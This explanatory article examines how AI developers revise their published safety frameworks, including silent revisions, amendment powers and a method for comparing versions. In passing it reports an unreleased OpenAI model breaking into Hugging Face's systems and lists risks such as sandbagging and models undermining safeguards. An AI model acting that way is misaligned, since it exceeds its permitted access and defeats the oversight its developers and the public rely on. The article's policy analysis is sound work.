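# Why AI companies can quietly rewrite their safety commitments, and how technical enforcement could bind them

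## What a published safety framework promises and who can change it

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will deal with the risk that its most capable models help to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised in its framework to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped that promise in March 2025, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of danger thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

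The explanation may well be right, but the company that made the promise also released itself from it, and other developers can amend their frameworks too. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called its framework "a living document" in the first edition, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its own. Anyone relying on a sentence in one of these documents needs to know what it commits the developer to and whose agreement is needed to change it.

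### How frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed three months later. Publishing such frameworks became an expectation in 2024, when developers voluntarily committed to it at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written ahead of the next summit in Paris, reports the company's progress on its pledges at Seoul and at the earlier Bletchley summit, starting with the Preparedness Framework.

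*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change, counts twelve developers that have published one since the Seoul summit. They include Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the Korean company Naver and xAI, which makes the Grok models. Seven of the twelve have issued at least one revised version.

The European Union and California have since attached legal duties to frameworks, and some developers meet those duties with a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet them and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Whether a commitment is tied to a legal duty can therefore depend on which document contains it.

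### What a framework contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because its parts are easy to tell apart. It begins with the three risk domains OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of models to speed up AI research. To qualify, a domain must have a plausible and measurable route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

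In each domain, OpenAI sets two thresholds of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. A "High" model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a "Critical" model creates a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, for example, a High model gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and a Critical model might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

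OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment and sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. It can add what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. The scores inform the decision but don't settle it, because OpenAI reserves the right to make a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

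A framework also sets out safeguards and the consequences of a model reaching a given risk level. Some safeguards counter malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by monitoring what people ask it to do. Others protect against theft of the model or against misalignment, where the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model it rates High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model it rates Critical, it also promises safeguards during development.

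Other frameworks vary this approach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found capability thresholds in nine policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But xAI relies much more than most on numerical benchmarks, and Nvidia and Cohere focus on risks in particular fields of use.

The strength of the promises also varies, sometimes within one document. Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Anthropic's current policy covers most of that range. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company no longer promises to follow those industry recommendations alone, and it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

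### One if-then commitment, step by step

Many frameworks center on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is one example.

If a model meets either of two conditions, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model equipped with tools meets the first condition if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, with no human help. It meets the second if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

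Several human decisions stand between the two halves. Staff run the tests and compile a report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads it and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs more testing. The group's recommendations go to the chief executive, or to someone the chief executive designates, who takes the final decision and can act without the group. The end of the halt is in OpenAI's hands too, because OpenAI specifies the standard. (Specifying it on paper is not quite enough: a Critical system must also have sufficient safeguards in place while development goes on.)

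OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the commitment to a real model. It determined on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In July another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.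 Some Astra work continued in research environments that met stricter security standards, but a significant number of jobs stayed paused. OpenAI's publication list, *Safety Systems*, now includes an overview of Astra that refers to its critical cybersecurity capabilities without the earlier "might".

Whether a partial pause counts as halting further development depends partly on whether a model that *may* be Critical has reached the threshold, and OpenAI decides whether it has. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical, and therefore before the promise to halt development applied.

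### Who can change the text

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their amendment procedures in the frameworks themselves.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No particular office |
| Who only advises | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who approves | Board of directors | Chief executive or a designee; the board may reverse the decision |
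| Can an outsider refuse? | No | No |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest to an outsider of the parties in the table. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes an early description of the Trust as an independent body of five trustees, insulated from financial interest in the company, who would elect a majority of the board within four years. Under that plan, the Trust has indirect influence over amendments through the directors it elects.

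Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no direct veto over changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, although the policy gives it a veto over some other decisions. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers for its Risk Reports, the periodic assessments it publishes of the dangers its models pose. It also needs approval for a Risk Report itself when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. The board could remove these powers, because it only has to consult the Trust before rewriting the policy.

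At OpenAI, the chief executive holds more of the power, and the chief executive's office appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The framework is explicit that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's power to reverse a decision is a real check, but it applies only after the decision is made and only if the directors choose to use it. Both companies can also change the rules for amending their frameworks.

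Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also revise their frameworks. Zhu counts four versions from Google DeepMind, two from Meta and five from xAI, and xAI published no account of what changed in any of its four revisions. Anyone assessing a commitment from one of these companies needs to answer the table's questions using the current version of its framework.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from American courts' use of sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and judges the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories to have the weakest institutional design. This is one analyst's rating, but the procedures at Anthropic and OpenAI support it, at least on how commitments can be amended.

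In response to this sort of worry, Anthropic says its updates follow a defined process. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) commits to logging every change both there and in a changelog inside the policy document. The policy requires it to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Since May 2025 it has also issued a redline, a marked-up copy showing every textual difference, with each new version except the comprehensive rewrite of February 2026. Anthropic also has a reason to amend the policy, because it found that its most accurate tests for dangerous abilities change too often for the board to approve them in advance.

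This is a good deal more than xAI offers. It governs how Anthropic changes a promise and how the public finds out, but it doesn't limit which promises Anthropic may change.

### Four ways a promise loses force

Open amendment is the easiest to see because the developer edits the text and tells readers which commitment changed. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. The changelog gives the old rule, the new rule and the reason, so even readers who disagree can see what changed. Anthropic's stated reason was that some of the material had become too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company.

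A developer can also amend its framework and leave the change out of its own account of the revision. Zhu calls this silent revision, a term that implies nothing about motive. OpenAI's first framework contained a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access". Zhu found that the 2025 version had only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and that none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change. A developer can also replace the file but keep the same version label or web address. Zhu found nine such replacements, two of which changed what a commitment required.

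A developer can also change how it interprets its policy without changing the text. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The wording in the February 2026 version could mean either a doubling in the rate of AI progress or a doubling in researchers' productivity. These can differ widely, because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress. Anthropic publicly adopted the first meaning by amending the text that April. The Responsible Scaling Officer has the authority to decide such questions, and if Anthropic had settled this one privately, comparing versions of the policy would not have revealed the decision. Anthropic did something similar in 2024, when it replaced the autonomy test specified in its policy without amending the policy. It later acknowledged that one reading of the text would have required an amendment.

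A developer can also break a commitment without changing its wording or reinterpreting it. In the same 2024 self-review, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal, which is easy to accept for a three-day delay. It then openly amended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, so an evaluation at four months, which would have breached the old rule, would now comply.

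A reader can identify openly announced amendments from the changelog alone, but has to compare both versions of the text to find silent ones. Reinterpretation and non-compliance may not change the text at all, so to detect them, an outsider needs evidence of what the company did.

### Written rules and technical checks

The written rules discussed so far depend on people complying with them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a rule that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. This rule works only if the people in charge of a launch wait for the review.

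A technical check is a control in software or hardware that blocks an action unless a stated condition is met. OpenAI runs one called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. A research job gets an identification number from a central service and presents it with each request for output from a model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised. Once a monitoring system orders a job to stop, the job's requests begin to fail within 35 seconds. If Control Room goes down, all requests fail. The check applies whether or not a researcher remembers the policy or agrees with it.

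OpenAI requires an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk, for every research job that uses AI agents. The approval is still a judgment, and Control Room does not decide whether the research is safe. OpenAI also wrote the rules that Control Room applies, and can rewrite them. Engineers would call this power the update authority. While the developer holds it, a technical check makes a rule harder for employees to break, but the company can still change the rule about as freely as when it was only written in a document.

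## Collecting the versions: what each developer changed from 2023 to 2026

If a developer can rewrite its own rules, in software or on paper, anyone holding it to them first has to establish which text was in force on a given day. That can take some work. Meta's framework of February 2025 exists as two different files with the same version number and date. xAI has changed both the title and the contents of its framework. A copy of Anthropic's policy page from late May 2026 lists version 3.3 as the latest, but version 3.4 took effect six weeks later.

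### Building the record

The search for old versions starts on the developer's own site. Anthropic keeps its old versions on one page, with effective dates and links to redlines. If a developer has no such page or has overwritten a file, the search moves to its announcement posts and then to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that stores dated copies of web pages. Zhu searched in that order for twelve developers and took fourteen files from the Archive, including OpenAI's April 2025 framework as first published. The copy Zhu got from OpenAI was a replacement from June.

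The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a tracker called AI Policy Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced edits. Zhu used trackers to find candidate versions but never relied on a tracker alone as evidence that a version existed. Zhu also refused to infer a missing version from a gap in the numbering. That was sensible, because the earliest public version of Meta's framework is 1.1, and OpenAI went from "Beta" straight to version 2.

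The next step is to compute a hash for each file. Zhu used SHA-256, which derives a string from a file's contents that changes if even one character does. If the file at a familiar address produces a new hash, the developer has put a different file there, but the hash doesn't show how different it is. OpenAI's June 2025 replacement differs from the original in some punctuation and a stray passage that had appeared twice, yet its hash changed as completely as if OpenAI had deleted a threshold. The last step is therefore to extract the text of both files and compare them.

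Zhu found nine replacements that kept the same label, and most are trivial. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired some broken text. Two days after publishing its August 2025 framework, xAI removed "AISI", an abbreviation for government AI safety institutes, from the list of organisations it had worked with to identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. This edit changed the public account of who had helped, but it didn't change any commitment. The only two material changes in Zhu's file-by-file comparison are both in Meta's file.

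Changelogs need saving too, because they are usually part of the file. When Anthropic replaced version 2.0 in November 2024, it changed only the changelog, adding a link to version 1.0.

The dates below come from Zhu's list of documents.

| Developer | Labelled versions | Files replaced under the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 (19 Sep 2023), 2.0 (15 Oct 2024), 2.1 (31 Mar 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 Feb 2026), 3.1 (2 Apr 2026), 3.2 (29 Apr 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 Jul 2026) | 2.0 (1 Nov 2024), 2.1 (2 Apr 2025) |
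| OpenAI | Beta (18 Dec 2023), 2 (15 Apr 2025) | 2 (11 Jun 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 Feb 2025), 3.0 (22 Sep 2025), 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) | 2.0 (13 Feb and 28 Mar 2025) |
| Meta | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025), 2 (7 Apr 2026) | 1.1 (28 Mar 2025) |
| xAI | Drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025), then 20 Aug 2025, 30 Dec 2025 and 30 Jun 2026 | August version (22 Aug 2025) |
| Microsoft | 1 (8 Feb 2025), second version (Feb 2026) | 1 (26 Feb 2025) |
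| Naver | First version (17 Jun 2024), 2.0 (7 Jul 2026) | None |

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have each issued one labelled version. Magic, which makes coding models, accounts for the ninth replaced file.

For most of these revisions, Zhu also matched each commitment in the old text to its counterpart in the new and counted how many Anthropic, OpenAI and the others had weakened, strengthened or added. In these counts, "weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved to another document. A commitment that was partly weakened and partly strengthened also counts as weakened, a rule that makes the totals look a little worse for the developers than a neutral tally would.

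### Anthropic

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their tier, or AI Safety Level (ASL). Version 2.0 instead said that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance as those safeguards.

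Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account of the revision that identified this change. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This was partly true, because Anthropic still promised in Version 2.2 to pause training if a model in development matched one that required ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. In 2024, Anthropic gave up the general form of the pause, which had applied at every level.

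Anthropic did list many other changes in the changelog reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which covers every version since the first. The longest entry is for October 2024. From then on, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer automatically triggered higher safety standards, but prompted further evaluation and faster preparation. Anthropic dropped two fixed numbers from its testing method, for the computing power it would spend on drawing out a model's abilities and for the safety margin below a threshold. It also stopped promising ASL-2 protection against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's outputs.

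Version 2.0 also added a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, reports on capabilities and safeguards, and more duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer. Zhu counts 47 commitments weakened, 10 strengthened and 22 added.

In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests one level ahead. Under the old rule, the tests for ASL-4 would have been due by about May, when Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections. The company also added a threshold in version 2.1 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It split its AI research threshold into two, one for the full automation of entry-level research work and one for a dramatic acceleration of progress.

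Anthropic's most disputed edit changed a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets out which thieves Anthropic must be able to keep away from a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Before version 2.2, the only insiders explicitly excluded from this requirement were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor, arguing that the dangers at this level did not depend much on theft by employees.

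Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. The day after Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, Greenblatt accused the company of having "quietly weakened" the requirement about a week earlier. The new wording counted an employee as sophisticated if they had any access to systems that process model weights, and Greenblatt suspected this could describe a large share of the technical staff.

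"Quietly" only partly describes this change. Version 2.2 was the first for which Anthropic published a redline, so anyone who looked at the policy page could see the change. Greenblatt pointed readers to the redline and thanked the company for keeping the page. But outsiders had only about a week to notice an edited footnote before the standard came into use, and Anthropic did not explain why it made the change when it did.

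After the comprehensive rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy four more times in under five months:

- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** clarified the AI research threshold, changed how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Anthropic described the changes as mostly clarifications. Zhu found that 56 of 61 commitments stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new.
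- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** strengthened outside oversight. This is where the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its say over the choice of reviewers, along with the power to request reviews and a right to regular briefings.
- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The changelog gives neither the old wording nor the new, so a reader needs the redline to learn whether the threshold rose or fell.
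- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** narrowed the internal circulation of unredacted Risk Reports. It also let each report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, allowed different reviewers to examine different parts of a report, and required Anthropic to disclose publicly, at a high level, when it has redacted something.

Version 3.4 also changed the AI research threshold again. Anthropic introduced this threshold in October 2024, split it in March 2025, and in February 2026 wrote of compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April it clarified which kind of doubling this meant. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of a runaway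 acceleration, and a steady trend might just continue. It admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On 12 November, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still linked to version 3.4 of the policy. A successor may be coming, since Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that it was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most capable models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, summarising a TechCrunch report.

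Anthropic keeps a separate archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for its safety roadmap, the list of public goals that accompanies the policy. When it completes or meaningfully modifies a goal, it moves the old text there. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It reported reaching that goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and took it off the roadmap on 19 October. Readers can check that claim against the goal's original wording in the archive. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes changes to the policy since the previous report, which readers can compare with the changelog.

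### OpenAI

OpenAI has revised its framework only once, in April 2025, but that revision was large. Zhu counts 30 commitments weakened, two strengthened and ten added.

OpenAI announced several of the biggest changes itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would now handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures may work, but none is an if-then commitment. Since April 2025, a model could become far more persuasive without reaching any capability threshold or requiring a report to the Safety Advisory Group.

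This revision also added the clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements after a rival's risky release. OpenAI described the clause that same day in the announcement and, as Zhu notes, in the eleventh of the changelog's twelve items.

The changelog doesn't mention a footnote on modified models, which Zhu counts as a weakening of the policy. The footnote says that if a model falls below the High threshold, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This is reasonable in most cases, because a compressed copy of a harmless model is usually harmless too. It is harder to justify for fine-tuning, since a developer may fine-tune a model to make it better at something. Whether a fine-tuned model needs more safety measures then depends on what "ordinarily" covers, which OpenAI decides.

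OpenAI also added a list of research categories, which are risks that did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking but for which it would develop tests. They include sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, attempts by a model to undermine its safeguards, and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt. The company introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe how it designs its protections and checks that they work.

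OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026. Zhu's collection, whose coding rules date from September, still has the April 2025 text as the latest version, followed only by the June 2025 replacement file. OpenAI has since described new practices in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which should be recorded under its own name and date. Describing new practices does not withdraw old promises, so OpenAI should still be measured against the April 2025 wording unless it publishes a framework that replaces it.

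### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The September revision, version 3.0, removed a number from the threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, the clearest such removal in any of these documents. In version 2.0, as Zhu quotes it, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 drops the "2x", requires that the model has "been used" that way, and compares progress with "historical rates". In announcing version 3.0, DeepMind said it had sharpened its definitions.

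The missing "2x" matters because outsiders can use a number to challenge a company's assessment. Anthropic kept a doubling in its own version of this threshold. In a review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, METR calculated from unpublished figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, and judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody could have that disagreement about "substantially accelerating from historical rates", because each side could choose its own meaning of "substantially" and its own historical period for comparison.

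The change from "can or has been used" to "has been used" may matter just as much. Read literally, the new text does not cover a model that could produce the acceleration but has not yet done so, even though developers test models early to find out what they could do.

Version 3.0 also allowed DeepMind to consider a model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of competitors' models, when deciding whether to deploy it. OpenAI had added its clause on rivals' releases five months before version 3.0, and five months after it Anthropic stopped promising to meet its industry-wide standards even if other companies didn't. Within a year, all three companies had made some of their caution depend on what the others do. Each change looks like a local judgment when read by itself, so readers need a dated record across companies to see that they moved together.

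Zhu counts 17 commitments weakened, seven strengthened and eight added in DeepMind's September revision. In the next revision, version 3.1, DeepMind strengthened ten commitments, added eleven and weakened six. It also started listing past changes in the document.

### Meta

Meta dated its first framework 3 February 2025. By 28 March, Meta had replaced it with a different file that had the same version number and date. The original applied to models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available. Meta deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable ones. Zhu rightly counts this as a material change, since it affects whether the document's other promises apply to a given model.

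The second material change was to the rule for when Meta would withhold a model. Meta replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario", a term the document defines. Meta also changed "i.e." to "e.g." in its definition of a new kind of harm, which turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu judged this edit immaterial, but a lawyer might disagree. Meta published no account of any of these edits, so someone who downloaded the framework in February would have had no reason to download it again.

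Meta was much more open about its 2026 revision, which it renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The changelog records that the measure for models at the High threshold changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than those labels suggest. Under the old text, Meta flatly promised not to release a High model externally, but it was also supposed to reduce the risk to a moderate level. Under the new text, Meta will deploy such a model externally only if it has "strong additional evidence" that its mitigations will withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

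The change still weakens the commitment, because Meta replaced a default of withholding the model with permission to release it under a condition that Meta itself judges. However, Meta must now produce a kind of evidence that the old text did not mention. The headline change is not representative of the whole document, in which Zhu counts 13 commitments strengthened, 11 weakened and 57 added, the most additions in any revision.

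### xAI

Without changelogs or announcements, readers have to reconstruct xAI's revisions from the files alone. The company issued two drafts ten days apart in February 2025, and Zhu found one material change between them, a weakening. The August 2025 version, the first not labeled a draft, weakened 17 commitments, strengthened ten and added seven. One of the weakened commitments was a promise to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards by attacking them.

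In December 2025 the company made a small revision under a new title, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened one. The company was silent about this revision too, although most of the changes were improvements.

xAI's June 2026 revision was larger. It weakened 24 commitments, strengthened ten and added ten. Until then, xAI's condition for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. xAI had also planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. Under the new text, xAI judges whether each risk is acceptable by applying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security.

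The old threshold was lenient, since a model could have lied in 49 of every 100 tests and still passed. But anyone with access to the model and the benchmark could have checked whether xAI was following its rule, whereas the new criteria leave the judgment to the company. METR's description of xAI as unusually reliant on numerical benchmarks also no longer fits this part of the framework, so people who rate frameworks have good reason to state which version they read.

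### Microsoft and Naver

By Zhu's count, Microsoft's February 2026 revision weakened nine commitments, strengthened four and added eight. The company had promised to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog describes this as adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", which is accurate but omits that the interval doubled.

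In 2024, Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance grew sixfold. In version 2.0 (July 2026), it replaced that schedule with an assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. A press release said that separate criteria for context, use and impact would replace the single performance criterion. Zhu counts 11 commitments weakened, four strengthened and nine added, but the number of additions is too high because the comparison relied on an English summary of the 2024 text.

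### What a version record cannot show

Even a careful record has gaps. An archived copy proves that a text was public on the day someone saved it, so two differing copies show only that the text changed sometime between those days. They miss any version the developer posted and replaced in between. Developers can also withdraw old texts. Zhu could not retrieve three earlier versions of a compliance document that Anthropic maintains alongside its policy, although their changelog entries survive.

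Some commitments never enter a framework. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a blog post that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). He also recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own. The amendment procedure in Anthropic's policy applies to changes in that policy, so it would not protect a promise made only in a post. If Anthropic shortened the wait to seven days, the change might never appear in the policy's changelog.

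A company can also apply its policy without editing the text. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This was perhaps the most important event in the threshold's history, but the policy's text did not change, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Zinner found the statement by comparing three versions of one paragraph in the prospectus, much as Zhu had compared versions of the frameworks. An earlier sentence, which said that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, no longer appeared.

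A dated record establishes the order of events but not the motives behind them. Anthropic redefined its AI research threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the date by which METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed it. The company may have wanted more leeway, or it may have fixed a bad definition just as it began to matter, since people tend to notice bad definitions at that point.

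Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security had fallen short of the old standard before the company changed it in the May 2025 footnote, but allowed that temporary measures might have kept the company in compliance. Only evidence about the security itself could show whether Anthropic complied, because the two versions of the footnote would be the same either way.

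## Comparing two versions to find changes the developer did not announce

A reader who relies on the developer's own list of changes, instead of comparing the two versions of a framework, can miss many of them. Zhu found that in the eight revisions that came with some published account of what changed, the developers clearly identified only 36% of the material changes. They referred vaguely to another 34% and did not mention the remaining 30%.

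Most earlier assessments graded frameworks at a single point in time. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave the best, Anthropic's, 34%. They noticed that some commitments had weakened between versions, and warned that without change logs outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat. Zhu's method quantifies this problem, and anyone with both versions, the developer's account of the changes and a spreadsheet can use it.

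### The comparison, step by step

The first step is to list every commitment in the older text. Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment if the developer, or a named role inside the company, is the one acting and the verb commits them to something, however weakly. A plain statement such as "we test every model before release" counts as a full-strength commitment, because the present tense in a policy document works as a standing promise. Definitions, descriptions of risk and reports of past tests don't count.

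The next step is to find each commitment's successor, meaning the passage in the new text that governs the same subject, even if the developer has moved or reworded it. The developer may have kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or relocated it so that it appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. A second pass through the new text picks up additions, which have no predecessor.

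The next step is to decide whether each change is material. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what consequence follows. From strongest to weakest, the terms for an obligation are "will", "aim to", "may", and "encourage". Zhu treats a list introduced by "including" as a guarantee for every item on it, so dropping an item is material, while a list introduced by "for example" only illustrates a rule that stands without it.

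The final step is to read only the developer's account of the revision. The change is *announced* if a reader would learn from this account that the commitment changed and in which direction. A line about a whole class of commitments is enough if it gives the right direction. The change is *partly announced* if the developer named the commitment or its class without giving the direction or the substance of the change, and *silent* if the developer named neither. Generic lines about "refined processes" don't count. An employee's personal post doesn't count either, because it isn't the company's account.

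Two rates follow from these codes:

Strict silent revision rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The difference between the two rates is the share of changes that the developer partly announced. Neither rate exists for xAI, because it published no account of any revision.

### OpenAI's revision, coded by hand

Zhu traced 41 commitments from OpenAI's 2023 framework into its 2025 one. Nine did not change materially. The other 32 did, and OpenAI added ten, which makes 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as unannounced and is 24/42, or 0.57. The lenient rate counts only the changes OpenAI did not announce at all and is 10/42, or 0.24. Of the 24 changes counted in the strict rate, 19 are weakenings.

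Three passages show how the coding works. The easiest to code concerns safety drills, which were meant to rehearse the company's response to a fast-moving emergency. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "will call for safety drills at a recommended minimum yearly basis". The 2025 framework contains no such commitment. In the tenth item of the changelog, OpenAI wrote that it was deprioritising the drills in favour of continually attacking and assessing its own safeguards. "Deprioritise" understates the change, since the commitment was dropped, but the removal counts as announced because a reader of the changelog would know which promise had weakened.

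OpenAI gave up its promise of outside audits with much less notice. In 2023 it wrote that its risk evaluations and the corresponding mitigations "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties", at a pace set by the Safety Advisory Group or on request from the company's leadership or board. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate a model only if it decides that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and "when available and feasible". OpenAI did not mention audits in its announcement post or in any of the twelve changelog items. The closest item, the sixth, notes that deeper evaluations may include consulting human experts. By Zhu's rules this is a silent weakening, like the loss of the neighbouring promise on external research and government access.

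The borderline case is fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a particular job. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" as well as base models, because a model trained for a specific attack may be more dangerous than the ordinary one. In 2025 it promised instead to tailor its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, and gave fine-tuning "if the weights will be released" as an example. OpenAI still promises to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. But it no longer promises to test fine-tuned versions of a model that outsiders cannot retrain, so the commitment is narrower and the change counts as a weakening.

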